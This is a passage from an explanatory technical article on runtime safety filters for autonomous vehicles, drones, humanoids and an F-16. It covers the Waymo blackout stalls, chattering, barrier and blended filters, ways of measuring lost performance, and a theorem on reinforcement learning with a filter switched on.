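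A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the jam could depend on moving particular cars first. A system that treats each car as independent cannot work out that order. Waiting would have been reasonable for a single car, but the cars faced the same conditions and ran the same software, so many waited at once.

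The county transport authority, SFCTA, later reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's filing shows that this figure counts stops rather than cars. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says some of these stops didn't involve a dark signal because the cars were stuck in traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, staff, tow trucks or emergency workers had to move the car. SFCTA counted at least 63 such retrievals, including at least two by first responders.

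The harm depended more on where the cars stopped than on how often. SFCTA reported that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Getting help was also slow. According to The Voice of San Francisco, city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

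Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable" in a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was new, and that they no longer suited the fleet's size. It has since changed the software so that it can mark a region as blacked out. Cars there then treat dark signals as part of the outage and request confirmation less often. A sudden rise in requests now also triggers an internal alert.

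This loosens a safety check, and the case for it is fairly good. A dark signal is less ambiguous when the car has information about the blackout, so the extra check adds less. The 7,000 crossings also support the change, though that total doesn't separate the cars that requested confirmation from those that proceeded on their own. Waymo's cars might still occasionally misjudge a dark intersection, and with fewer checks an operator would have fewer chances to catch the mistake.

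The blackout also exposes the assumption that a stopped machine stays safe, which is built into many filters, including predictive ones that end their plans at a standstill. The assumption is correct for a cart facing a wall, but for a car in a traffic lane it is correct only if the failure set contains only collisions. If blocking an ambulance also counts as a failure, a car stopped in the middle of an intersection is outside the safe set. AI agents that refuse whenever they are unsure are built on the same assumption that doing nothing does no harm.

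When Waymo suspended its service, it told its cars to pull over and park. This is a better fallback than stopping in the lane, but it is harder to guarantee because the car needs a free space at the kerb and a clear route to it. A filter that relied on pulling over would have to check for both before letting the car enter an intersection, so it would hold the car back more often in heavy traffic.

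## Why are interventions abrupt, and can they be made smooth?

A least-restrictive filter is abrupt by design, because any earlier intervention would alter an action that was still safe. The cart's rider feels no braking in one cycle and the full 2 m/s² in the next. Smoother filters exist, but they intervene earlier, so they alter some safe actions that a least-restrictive filter would allow.

### Full override at the boundary

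Oh and colleagues call this kind of filter a last-resort filter, and they built one for their racing simulator. When V falls to zero, the filter replaces all of the driver's steering, throttle and brake inputs with the fallback's. So a driver who was braking almost hard enough loses control of the steering as well. The fallback also adds some roughness because it is a neural network that was not rewarded for smooth driving during training.

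The override also has to end, and the task policy may then trigger it again. For example, a robot simpler than the cart might have its speed set directly by the computer, so that it needs no stopping distance. The robot is 5 cm from a wall, and the task policy proposes to drive towards the wall at 1 m/s, which would take it 10 cm in the next 0.1 s. The filter rejects this, and its fallback backs the robot away at 1 m/s, leaving it 15 cm from the wall. The same proposal is now safe, so the filter allows it, and the robot returns to where it started. This repeats five times a second for as long as the task policy keeps making the same proposal.

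This rapid switching is called chattering. In the example, every intervention prevents a collision, so an engineer who looked only for nuisance interventions would find nothing wrong. A fallback that only stopped the robot would avoid the chattering here. Machines with momentum are harder to hold at a limit, because a correction strong enough to stop their approach can also reverse it.

Chattering wears out motors and other actuators (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). It can also undermine safety, because engineers may not have tested the filter's model of the machine on commands that change so quickly (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, 2023). The machine's response may then differ from the prediction by more than the margins allow.

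A better model would not stop the chattering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues gave a simulated system a very accurate model, and the standard predictive filter still chattered. The task policy is part of the cause. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose task policy follows a reference motion that reaches into a forbidden region. The filter keeps the hand out, so the hand falls short of its target and the task policy reaches forward again. The robot's movements became noticeably jerky even in runs where it broke no constraint.

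### What γ does to the approach

A barrier filter can replace the sudden override with a gradual slowdown. For the robot with directly commanded speed, h can simply be the distance to the wall. The barrier condition then lets the robot use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining distance in each step, so its speed limit is

v ≤ γ · h / 0.1 s.

With γ = 0.1 and the wall 1 m away, the robot may approach at no more than 1 m/s. After one step at that speed, it is 0.9 m away and its limit drops to 0.9 m/s, then to 0.81 m/s after the next step, and so on. It needs 22 steps, or 2.2 s, to get within 0.1 m of the wall, because 0.9²² is the first power of 0.9 below 0.1.

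The table compares four settings for a robot that starts 1 m away and whose task policy always proposes 1 m/s.

| γ | Distance at which the speed limit falls to 1 m/s | Largest drop in speed in one step | Time to get within 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 m | 1 m/s | 0.9 s |
| 0.5 | 0.2 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.9 s |
| 0.2 | 0.5 m | 0.2 m/s | 1.3 s |
| 0.1 | 1 m | 0.1 m/s | 2.2 s |

All four settings protect the same safe set. Reducing γ from 1 to 0.5 halves the jolt without increasing the time taken to reach 0.1 m. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the remaining jolt to a fifth, but the approach takes more than twice as long. An engineer can therefore remove the worst of the jolt without lengthening the approach, at least on a machine this simple. Wabersich and colleagues describe the same choice between early corrections and late, aggressive overrides, and their filter for the electric drive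 also controls it with a single parameter.

### Why the smallest correction can be a false economy

A barrier filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, so each correction is as small as possible at that moment, but the corrections may still add up to a large total.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a pillar and has to be 1 m further to the left by the time it gets there. If it starts moving sideways 4 s ahead, a steady sideways acceleration of 0.125 m/s² is enough. If it starts 1 s ahead, it needs 2 m/s², which is 16 times as much. But driving straight on may still be permitted 4 s ahead, in which case a filter that considers only the present cycle makes no correction until later, when a gentle one is no longer enough.

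*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) measures total intervention by squaring the correction in each cycle and adding up the squares. With ten cycles a second, the total is 40 × 0.125² = 0.625 for the early swerve and 10 × 2² = 40 for the late one, which is 64 times as large. Squaring makes one large correction count as worse than several small ones, which roughly matches what a passenger would feel.

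### Counting corrections over several steps

A standard predictive filter chooses among safe plans by comparing only the first action of each plan with the task policy's proposal. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues extended this comparison to cover the next M steps, with each step weighted 0.85 times as much as the one before. The filter predicts the task policy's later proposals by running the policy on the model of the machine.

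The safety constraints don't change. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues proved that if the filter can find a safe plan at the start, it can find one at every later step, provided the model's errors stay within the assumed bound. A poor prediction of the task policy can make the corrections clumsy, but the filter still rejects unsafe plans.

The test used a small drone whose task policy tried to fly back and forth between points 1.5 m either side of the centre. The filter had to keep the drone within 0.75 m of the centre and below 0.5 m/s. Each version of the filter was tested in five flights. The commands were target positions, so the corrections are in metres.

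| Filter | Rate of change of commands | Largest correction | Steps corrected, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one step | 30.3 | 0.46 m | 76 |
| Two steps | 23.2 | 0.45 m | 81 |
| Five steps | 13.7 | 0.42 m | 175 |
| Ten steps | 6.2 | 0.30 m | 194 |
| One step, with a penalty for changing commands | 15.9 | 0.44 m | 299 |

With the ten-step filter, the drone's oscillation near the limit shrank from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The filter corrected 39% of steps instead of 15%, so it was more than twice as restrictive by number of interventions, but the overall size of its corrections fell by about a third. Most of the extra interventions were presumably small and came early enough to make the large ones unnecessary.

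The filter in the last row of the table uses a more obvious remedy, penalizing any rapid change in the commands. It reduced the chattering but intervened most often of all. In a simulation, it also altered an entirely safe path merely because the path changed direction quickly. The multi-step filter did not change that path.

The longer comparison takes more computation. In simulation, comparing over two steps increased the solve time at each time step by about 7%, five steps by 22% and ten steps by 60%. A more basic limitation is that the filter has to run the task policy in advance, which is impossible with a human operator, so it would need an approximation of the operator instead.

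### Learning what later corrections will cost

Autenrieb and colleagues' method does most of this computation before the machine starts, by training a neural network to estimate, for any state, the smallest total correction the filter will need from then on. During operation, the filter adds the size of a possible correction to the network's estimate for the next state. If the sum is higher than the estimate for the present state, the action leads to avoidable corrections later, so the filter penalizes it.

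The network doesn't affect which actions count as safe. Every action must still meet the barrier condition, and only the penalty for later corrections is a soft constraint. If the network's estimates are poor, the filter may make unhelpful corrections, but its actions will still meet the condition.

The test used a simulated drone flying past two spherical obstacles, from 100 starting states not used in training. The average total correction was 200.5 with an ordinary barrier filter and 101.3 with the learned one, a reduction of about 50%. Two more networks, trained from different random starting points, reduced it by almost the same amount. All the filters kept the drone safe, and all the flights reached the goal.

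In one run, the drone started at rest and the first proposed command met the barrier condition, so the ordinary filter passed it unchanged. The network estimated that this would add 2.04 to the total penalty for corrections. The learned filter instead made an immediate correction with a penalty of 0.72, which lowered the estimated penalty for later corrections by almost as much. Over the whole run, its total penalty was 93.6, compared with 218.0 for the ordinary filter. The drone's minimum distance from an obstacle also increased from 6 cm to 22 cm with the same barrier condition, as a side effect of turning early.

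A filter that planned 15 steps ahead did better still, with an average total of 83.8, but it took 25 ms per step on average. The learned filter took 3.3 ms and the ordinary one 0.3 ms. All three averages fit easily into this drone's 150 ms cycle, so the learned filter's speed advantage over the planning filter matters mainly for faster machines or smaller computers.

The evidence is narrow despite the 100 starts, because both obstacles stayed in the same places in training and testing, and the filter's model matched the simulation exactly. The network's estimates also apply to only one task policy. A robot that moves to a new building or gets a new controller would probably need a new network, and a human operator has no fixed policy to train the network on.

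### Nudging a human driver

Oh and colleagues designed their filter for that situation. It applies a barrier condition to the learned safety value V, with γ set to 0.3 (0.7 in their notation, which reverses the scale), and searches for the permitted input closest to the driver's own. It doesn't predict what the driver will do.

In practice, the filter searches only mixtures of the driver's input and the fallback's. It tries 2,000 mixtures and, among those that meet the condition, picks the one closest to the driver's input. Searching all possible inputs was less safe because the network's errors made some unsafe inputs look acceptable. The mixtures also draw on what the fallback has learned, which partly compensates for those errors.

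In a test of the filter, 83 people drove a simulated BMW round the Silverstone circuit with another car to overtake. Each person drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes in one of three groups, then for another five minutes without help. In the middle session, 29 people had the new filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had none. Participants knew only that they might receive assistance. Both filters used the same learned value, so comparing them isolates the effect of how they intervened.

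The new filter was active for more of the driving time than the last-resort filter (30.3% versus 19.7%), but it changed the driver's inputs less, by an average of 0.184 versus 0.305 on controls that run from −1 to 1. The car's jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes, was also significantly lower. Drivers with the new filter rated control, smoothness and satisfaction significantly higher than those with the last-resort filter.

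Drivers using the new filter had significantly fewer failures (collisions and departures from the track) than unaided drivers. Unaided drivers gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, but these were not significantly higher than the ratings from drivers using the new filter. The new filter also led to fewer failures than the last-resort filter, but again the difference was not significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that gradual intervention feels better than a late override, but much weaker evidence that it is safer.

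Oh and colleagues also tested ten values of γ, using a trained driving program instead of the human drivers. Smaller values, in the notation of the barrier condition above, made the car's motion smoother but changed the driver's inputs more. A value of 0.3 gave the best balance when they weighted jerk, abrupt control changes and interference with the driver equally. The best value depends on that weighting, and a racing driver might accept more jerk in return for more control.

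Because V comes from a neural network here, the low failure rate is an experimental result and has not been proved. The same is true of the last-resort filter. Smoothness may also have a drawback over time, if drivers begin to rely on the help. In the final session, when everyone drove unaided, average lap times got worse in both filter groups and improved in the group that had never had a filter. None of these differences was significant, but they are consistent with such reliance.

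### Blending commands in an F-16

Aircraft have less room for trial and error, and the F-16's existing ground-collision system takes over completely when it acts. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gradual alternative on the VISTA, an F-16 modified for trying out new flight software. Their filter sends the aircraft

(1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · fallback's command, with λ = e^(−βh).

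Here h is the smallest margin the jet would have if it began the fallback now, and β sets how late the handover comes. The fallback is a level 180-degree turn, which takes the jet away from a boundary. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control, but λ rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the fallback takes over completely.

Suppose the robot with directly commanded speed has a task policy that proposes 1 m/s and a fallback that stops it. If h is the distance to the wall in metres and β is 5, the blend lets the robot approach at 0.99 m/s when it is 1 m away, 0.92 m/s at 0.5 m and 0.39 m/s at 0.1 m. The filter needs to simulate the fallback but doesn't have to search for the best command, so the calculation stays manageable even for a complicated aircraft.

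Singletary and colleagues proved that the blend keeps the system inside the safe set, since only the fallback acts at the edge. Their proof applies to a model that treats the jet as a point mass and ignores wind. They then flew fourteen test scenarios in five flights over Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, location and g-force, which the scenarios combined. The altitude limits included both a floor and a ceiling. In one test, the pilot commanded rolls towards the map boundary for about 25 seconds while the jet flew along it.

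The filter completed all fourteen scenarios, but the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. To enforce these limits, the filter capped the commanded g-force instead of blending, and the jet's real response was more complicated than the model's. An extra margin on the cap would have prevented the overshoot.

The jet also bounced gently up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them, which is a slower version of chattering. As the jet moves away from the limit, λ falls, the pilot's command gains weight, and the jet heads back. Singletary and colleagues could have damped the motion by giving the fallback more weight near the limit, but they chose to leave the pilot more control. They also found the filter somewhat conservative at low altitude, where it began to act relatively far from the altitude floor.

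Another drawback of blending is that, close to a limit, the filter weakens commands to turn away as well as commands to continue, because λ depends on the jet's state and not on what the pilot commands. In the altitude test this didn't last long, because λ dropped quickly once the jet began to pitch away from the limit.

The flights provide little evidence of how the system felt to fly. Singletary and colleagues used pilots' comments to tune the fallback manoeuvre, but they report no pilot ratings to compare with those of the 83 drivers.

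In a simulation in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025), a blended filter kept an aircraft behind a boundary but made it roll sharply from side to side, because the blending weight λ kept switching between 0 and 1. The paper's alternative also mixes the two commands, but it calculates the mixture directly from a formula. It kept the simulated aircraft safe and let it glide along the boundary without the rolling. It has not yet been tested with a pilot who is trying to defeat it.

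### Teaching the task policy to stop pushing

When the task policy is a neural network, engineers can also train it to avoid conflicts with the filter. According to *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, including the filter during training isn't enough. Whether the humanoid's task policy proposes to reach 5 cm or 20 cm into the forbidden region, the filter may produce the same movement. Both proposals then earn the same reward, so the training doesn't favour the smaller intrusion.

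Training therefore has to penalize the correction. This can still fail if the filter treats its limits as soft constraints, because the filter may respond to a more extreme proposal by relaxing the limit further rather than making a larger correction. The hand then goes deeper into the forbidden region with no increase in the penalty, so training has to penalize the relaxation as well.

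## How is lost performance measured, and is the loss unavoidable?

On the small drone, the ten-step filter intervened on more than twice as many steps as the standard filter but changed the commands less overall. It was therefore more restrictive when measured by how often it intervened, and less restrictive when measured by how much it changed the commands. The choice of measure matters because engineers tend to improve whatever they measure, and some measures improve when a filter becomes less safe.

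### Counting and sizing corrections

The intervention rate is the share of steps on which the filter changes the proposed action. It needs a threshold, because tiny changes rarely matter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues counted a correction only if it was at least 10% as large as the command the drone received. Above the threshold, every correction counts equally, regardless of its size or whether it prevents a crash. The rate also depends on the task policy, since a policy that keeps the drone in the middle of the room never triggers even a very strict filter.

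To measure size, they used a weighted norm. If uₖ is the action proposed at step k and ũₖ is the action the filter sends, the total correction is

√( Σₖ (uₖ − ũₖ)ᵀ R (uₖ − ũₖ) ).

The matrix R holds the weights. In the simplest case, each control has its own weight, and the formula squares each change, multiplies it by that control's weight, sums the results over all controls and steps, and takes the square root. A designer needs weights because controls have different units. A steering change of 0.2 radians matters far more than an acceleration change of 0.2 m/s², and the designer has to judge how much more.

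Suppose the cart's task policy proposes a steady speed and the filter must slow the cart by 1 m/s. One filter brakes at 2 m/s² for five cycles of 0.1 s, and another brakes at 0.5 m/s² for 20 cycles. With a weight of 1, the total correction is √(5 × 2²) = 4.5 for the first filter and √(20 × 0.5²) = 2.2 for the second. The second filter intervenes in four times as many cycles, but its total correction is half as large.

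Neither number measures how much of the correction was avoidable. Autenrieb and colleagues estimated this for one of their drone flights by searching offline for the corrections with the smallest total of squares that still met the same barrier condition. The smallest total they found was 74.4, compared with 218.0 for the ordinary barrier filter, so at least 65% of the ordinary filter's total was avoidable. The drone reached its goal with either filter, so a large total doesn't necessarily mean the task suffered.

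Jerk and the rate of change of the commands measure roughness. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' flights, even the ten-step filter more than doubled the commands' rate of change, from 2.6 without a filter to 6.2. But a frozen robot has no jerk, so these measures make sense only for robots that are still performing their task.

### Errors, returns and ratings

Completion time and task return come closer to what an operator cares about. The return is the sum of the rewards a designer assigns for progress on the task. But a low return doesn't show whether the filter or a poor task policy caused it. Completion times can mislead if experimenters average only the finished runs, because a robot that freezes on the hardest half of its runs may then look fast.

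The nuisance rate is the share of safe actions that the filter blocks, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Suppose a robot proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and its filter has a nuisance rate of 2% and a miss rate of 5%. The filter blocks 198 safe actions and 95 dangerous ones, so about two-thirds of its interventions are unnecessary. A user who sees only the interventions may reasonably think that the filter is usually wrong.

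When engineers can compute the maximal safe set, they can also measure what share of it the filter keeps. This measure doesn't depend on the task policy, but it weights all states equally, including those the task never requires. It would therefore have undervalued the neural barrier function on the simulated race track.

Of these measures, only user ratings reflect annoyance, but people can't rate a danger they didn't notice. In the racing study, for example, the unaided drivers rated their control highly even though they failed more often.

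### Violations against performance

Return and safety have to be measured together, because a filter can achieve an excellent return by never intervening or a perfect safety record by never letting the robot move. A fair comparison therefore requires running each filter at several settings and plotting violations against return. At a given violation rate, the better filter is the one with the higher return.

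Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide the data for such a curve in *FAITH*. They simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk at a commanded speed while keeping its whole body out of protected regions, which represented spaces occupied by people. They ran a barrier filter at four gain settings. The gain works like γ, so the filter intervenes later when the gain is higher. They also tested their own filter, which uses neural networks. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

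| Filter | Runs with a violation, out of 4,096 | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 804 | 2,428 |
| Barrier filter, gain 5 | 213 | 2,373 |
| Barrier filter, gain 1 | 12 | 2,362 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0.1 | 2 | 2,182 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0 | 2 | 2,094 |
| Zhang and colleagues' learned filter | 2 | 2,365 |

Lowering the gain from 5 to 1 eliminated about 200 violations and reduced return by 11 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 eliminated ten more violations and reduced return by another 180 points. Someone who tested only gains of 5 and 0 would conclude that safety requires giving up 279 points, when the robot could avoid most of the violations with almost no loss of return.

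The learned filter had as few violations as the most cautious barrier filters, with about the same return as the barrier filter at a gain of 1. However, its task policy was trained with the filter on, while the barrier filters corrected the actions of a policy trained without one, so the table doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the filter itself.

In a harder version of the task, the robot was pushed at the start of each run. The learned filter had the highest safety rate, at 85.5%, but the most cautious barrier filter had 84.5%, and a gap that small could be chance. The learned filter's return was 80, compared with 115.5 for the barrier filter, a loss that the safety rate alone would not show. Zhang and colleagues explain that their robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected region when it had to.

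Measuring the safe end of these curves takes many runs. If a filter has no violations in n runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Even 4,096 runs without a violation would rule out only rates above roughly 0.07%.

### Where the lost return goes

A curve shows what the present design achieves, but an engineer also needs to know whether a better design could do more. For this it helps to compare four returns. The numbers here are invented:

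| | Return |
|---|---|
| Best controller with no safety limits | 100 |
| Best controller that never fails | 90 |
| Best task policy combined with this filter | 70 |
| The present task policy combined with this filter | 60 |

The gap between 100 and 90 is the loss due to the safety requirement, since only risky behaviour can earn that return. The gap between 90 and 70 is the filter loss, caused by the filter blocking safe actions that a good controller would use. The gap between 70 and 60 is the policy loss, caused by the task policy making poor use of the actions the filter permits.

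On the cart, the time lost by braking 1 m from the wall is the loss that safety requires. If the filter brakes at 2 m, the extra time lost is filter loss. If the task policy also keeps pushing against the filter and makes the cart stop and start, that lost time is policy loss.

An operator sees only that the return has dropped by 40. Engineers can recover up to 30 of that without giving up safety, 20 with a more permissive filter and 10 with a better task policy. If they loosen the filter until the return exceeds 90, the amount above 90 can come only from risking failure.

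Engineers rarely know all these returns, but Zhang and colleagues ran a small test in which they could calculate the best safe return. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and has to stay within 1 unit of the centre. Two targets lie outside these limits, 2 units from the centre, and the reward at each step is minus the distance to the nearer target. The best safe controller had a return of −219.4.

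A policy trained with an exact barrier filter came within 0.03 of that. A different barrier filter ignored the limit on acceleration and compensated with a cautious setting, and a policy trained with it reached only −241.4, a filter loss of 22. With Zhang and colleagues' learned filter, the return was −220.6 if the policy had trained with the filter on and −230.5 if it hadn't, which suggests a policy loss of about 10. This last comparison is imperfect because the two filters had learned from different data and the second let the point leave its limits in 2.5% of runs.

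Loosening the barrier filter that ignored the acceleration limit raised its return to −187.5, far above the best safe return, but the point broke the limit in every run. Judged by return alone, this would have been the best filter in the test.

### The separation theorem

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A safety filter need not interfere with this training or limit what the policy can achieve, though many researchers had assumed it would. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh and colleagues, proves that a policy can reach the return of the best safe policy if it trains and operates with a least-restrictive filter. Filter loss and policy loss then disappear, and only the safety cost remains.

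The theorem requires this filter to be perfect, with no approximation. Every training run must start inside the maximal safe set. The machine, the rewards and the filter must follow rules that don't change over time, and the rewards must be bounded. The learning algorithm must converge on ordinary problems of this kind, and the conditions it relies on, such as trying enough different actions, must still hold with the filter on.

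The proof compares two equations. Let J(s) be the best return that any safe policy can collect from state s. It satisfies

J(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + ρ · E[J(next state)] },

where r is the reward for the present step, E is the average over possible next states, and ρ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With the filter on, the policy can propose any action a, but the machine carries out the filter's output φ(s, a). The best return is then

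J_φ(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + ρ · E[J_φ(next state)] }.

The filter sends only safe actions, so no proposal can do better than the best safe action. It also passes every safe action unchanged, so the policy can take any safe action by proposing it. Both equations therefore maximize over the same set of actions, which makes them the same equation. Discounting ensures that it has only one solution, so J and J_φ are equal.

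For example, suppose the cart is 1.2 m from the wall at 2 m/s, and its task policy can brake at 2 or 1 m/s², hold its speed, or accelerate at 1 m/s². A least-restrictive filter that runs every 0.1 s allows everything except accelerating, which it replaces with full braking. The three safe actions are still available, so the filter hasn't removed any action the best safe policy would use. A more cautious filter that also blocked holding speed might have removed the best action.

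The proof doesn't depend on how the filter chooses its substitute action. An abrupt switch to the fallback allows the same best return as a small correction, because the best policy can propose safe actions itself and never trigger the filter. The same reasoning applies to a conservative filter that passes its permitted actions unchanged. Training can reach the best return available through that filter, which is 70 in the invented example, but no more. Training with the filter on can therefore eliminate policy loss, but reducing filter loss requires a more permissive filter.

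### Two tasks in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks, using a small wheeled robot. In the Goal task, the robot must reach a fixed point without crossing a square wall or hitting any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle while staying inside a wall.

They trained one neural network to estimate V and another to act as the fallback, and built two filters from them. One relied on the estimate of V. The other, called the rollout filter, simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, for 100 steps in total, and allowed the action only if the robot could safely come almost to a stop.

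The experiments compared these filters with two methods that had no filter. One used the same learning algorithm but ended each run at the first violation, so the policy lost any reward it could have earned afterward. The other, constrained policy optimization, limits the average amount of violation but doesn't forbid it.

Each method was trained five times from different random starting points. The rollout filter allowed no violations in either task. The filter based on V allowed some violations because of errors in the network, but fewer than either method without a filter. In the Goal task, both filters reached about the same return as the unfiltered algorithm. In the Circle task, the rollout filter reached a clearly higher return than the other methods, and in fewer steps. Oh and colleagues suggest that unfiltered policies kept hitting the wall as they tried to go faster, while the filter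 kept the robot on the track, collecting useful experience.

These results fit the theorem but don't test it directly. The best safe return in these tasks is unknown, so nobody can say whether the policies reached it. The unfiltered algorithm doesn't show the best return without safety limits, because it also lost reward after a violation. The count of zero violations covers only the task policy's training, which lasted 100,000 steps in the Goal task and 150,000 in the Circle task. The fallback had already trained for 2 million steps in simulation, where it presumably failed many times. Engineers can reuse the fallback for new tasks as long as the robot and the failure set stay the same.

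The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the filter is perfect. The robot in these tasks has 40 or 72 sensor readings, far too many for a computer to solve for V on a grid. Zhang and colleagues (2026) build directly on the theorem but acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee anything about their deployed controller, whose filter is an approximation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) identifies systems with many variables or incomplete sensing as the main obstacle to scaling up this kind of method, and lists deadlock under strict barrier filters as an open problem.

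Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to robots that start outside the maximal safe set, where the theorem doesn't apply. In that case, their filter moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. When the point on a line started too fast to stop in time, it overshot its limit by the same amount, on average, as under the best possible controller.

### Why learning can stall

The theorem concerns the return that training can eventually reach and doesn't limit how long that takes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analysed one reason it might take very long, which they call action aliasing. The filter turns different unsafe proposals into the same action, as with the humanoid reaching into a forbidden region, so they all earn the same reward.

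Many learning algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of its estimated return. Between two such proposals the slope is zero, so it can't guide the algorithm towards the safe range. In a simulated drone example, 50 such updates never brought the proposed action into the safe range, and the filter's corrected version wasn't the best safe action either. Errors in the estimated return can help, because they may give the algorithm a slope to follow.

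The remedy is again to penalize corrections, usually in proportion to their squared size. In principle, this doesn't lower the best attainable return, because the policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the safe action itself. But many algorithms explore by adding random variation to their actions. Near a limit, some of these actions would cross it and incur the penalty, so the policy may learn to stay farther from the limit than it needs to.

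Markgraf and colleagues tested the penalty in four simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each method. With an algorithm that explores in this way, the penalty clearly improved the return in the pendulum and drone balancing tasks, and slightly improved it in managing a building's energy use. It slightly reduced the return in a navigation task where the shortest route passes close to obstacles. With another algorithm, too large a penalty made performance on the pendulum much worse.

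Engineers can also give the learning algorithm the filter's equations, so that it can calculate how each proposal affects the final action. Aliasing remains, because a small change to an unsafe proposal often doesn't change the final action. Several training runs in the harder tasks failed to converge without further remedies. With those remedies, the method matched or beat ordinary training with a penalty but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

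### Training a drone with the filter on

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured how much return policies recover by training with the safety filter. Their simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight whose outer edges lay slightly beyond the permitted region, so it couldn't follow the path perfectly and stay safe. A perfect flight would have had a return of 250. The policies that trained with the filter also received a penalty when it corrected them and always started from safe states.

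| How the policy trained | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of commands with filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 83% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Filter on, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.2% |
| Filter on, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.2% |
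| Filter on, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.2% |

Adding the filter to a policy trained without it lowered performance by 22 points. Training with the filter recovered 14 of them. The other 8 are probably a mix of safety cost, filter loss and some remaining policy loss, which this experiment can't separate.

A simple penalty for violations recovered 10 of the 22 points without any filter in training. The filter's further 4-point advantage is small compared with the standard deviation between flights, which was about 14. The filter's main benefit was preventing almost all violations during training, since on a real drone these could cause crashes. A few violations still occurred because the filter's limits were soft constraints.

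Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the policy needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200. In five flights per policy with a real drone, the best filter-trained policy had a return of 316 out of a possible 375. A policy trained with only a penalty for violations reached 312, and one trained with neither the filter nor the penalty reached 264.

The gain from training with the filter on can be larger in other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated car to follow a circle, the return was 19.2 with the filter on during training and 9.0 without it, although the second figure varied widely between runs.

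Training with a filter can make the policy dependent on it. The drone policy with the best return, 214, scored only 31 without the filter. It had apparently learned to propose actions that worked only after correction. Larger correction penalties prevented this drop, but every policy broke some limits without the filter. For these policies, removing the filter would have reduced safety without improving performance.

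### Policies that can't be retrained

Engineers can't retrain a human driver in this way, and they may not have access to the inside of a controller they have bought. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives a limit on how much return a fixed policy can lose when a filter corrects it:

loss ≤ √2 · ρ · A · √D / (1 − ρ)².

Here A is the most that a single action can raise or lower the expected return, compared with the policy's usual behaviour. D is a limit on how far the filter shifts the policy's mix of actions in any state, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. If the filter barely changes the policy's behaviour, D is close to zero and so is the possible loss.

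For realistic values, the limit is too loose to be much use. With ρ = 0.99, A = 1 and D = 0.01, it allows a loss of 1,400, but if each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, D would have to be below about 0.0000005. The formula also assumes that D is finite, but D is infinite if a policy spreads its proposals smoothly over a range and the filter moves all the unsafe ones to a single action at the edge of the safe range.

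When the policy is fixed, engineers have to measure the lost performance in trials, and the filter is the only part of the system they can change to reduce it.

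## What do engineers loosen, and what protection does each change give up?

Engineers can make a filter intervene less by removing margin they have found to be unnecessary, or by accepting a higher risk of failure. Either change might move the cart's braking point by the same 20 cm, and the rider couldn't tell them apart in normal conditions. The difference shows only when the brakes are weak, a command is late or the sensor is wrong.

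### Replacing margin with information

The cart's filter acts 1.83 m from the wall, and 0.33 m of that is there in case the brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s². Suppose engineers test the brakes on wet and dry floors, with light and heavy loads, and never measure less than 1.8 m/s². The longest braking distance is then 1.11 m, so the filter can act at 1.61 m and still cover weak brakes, a late command and a sensing error at the same time.

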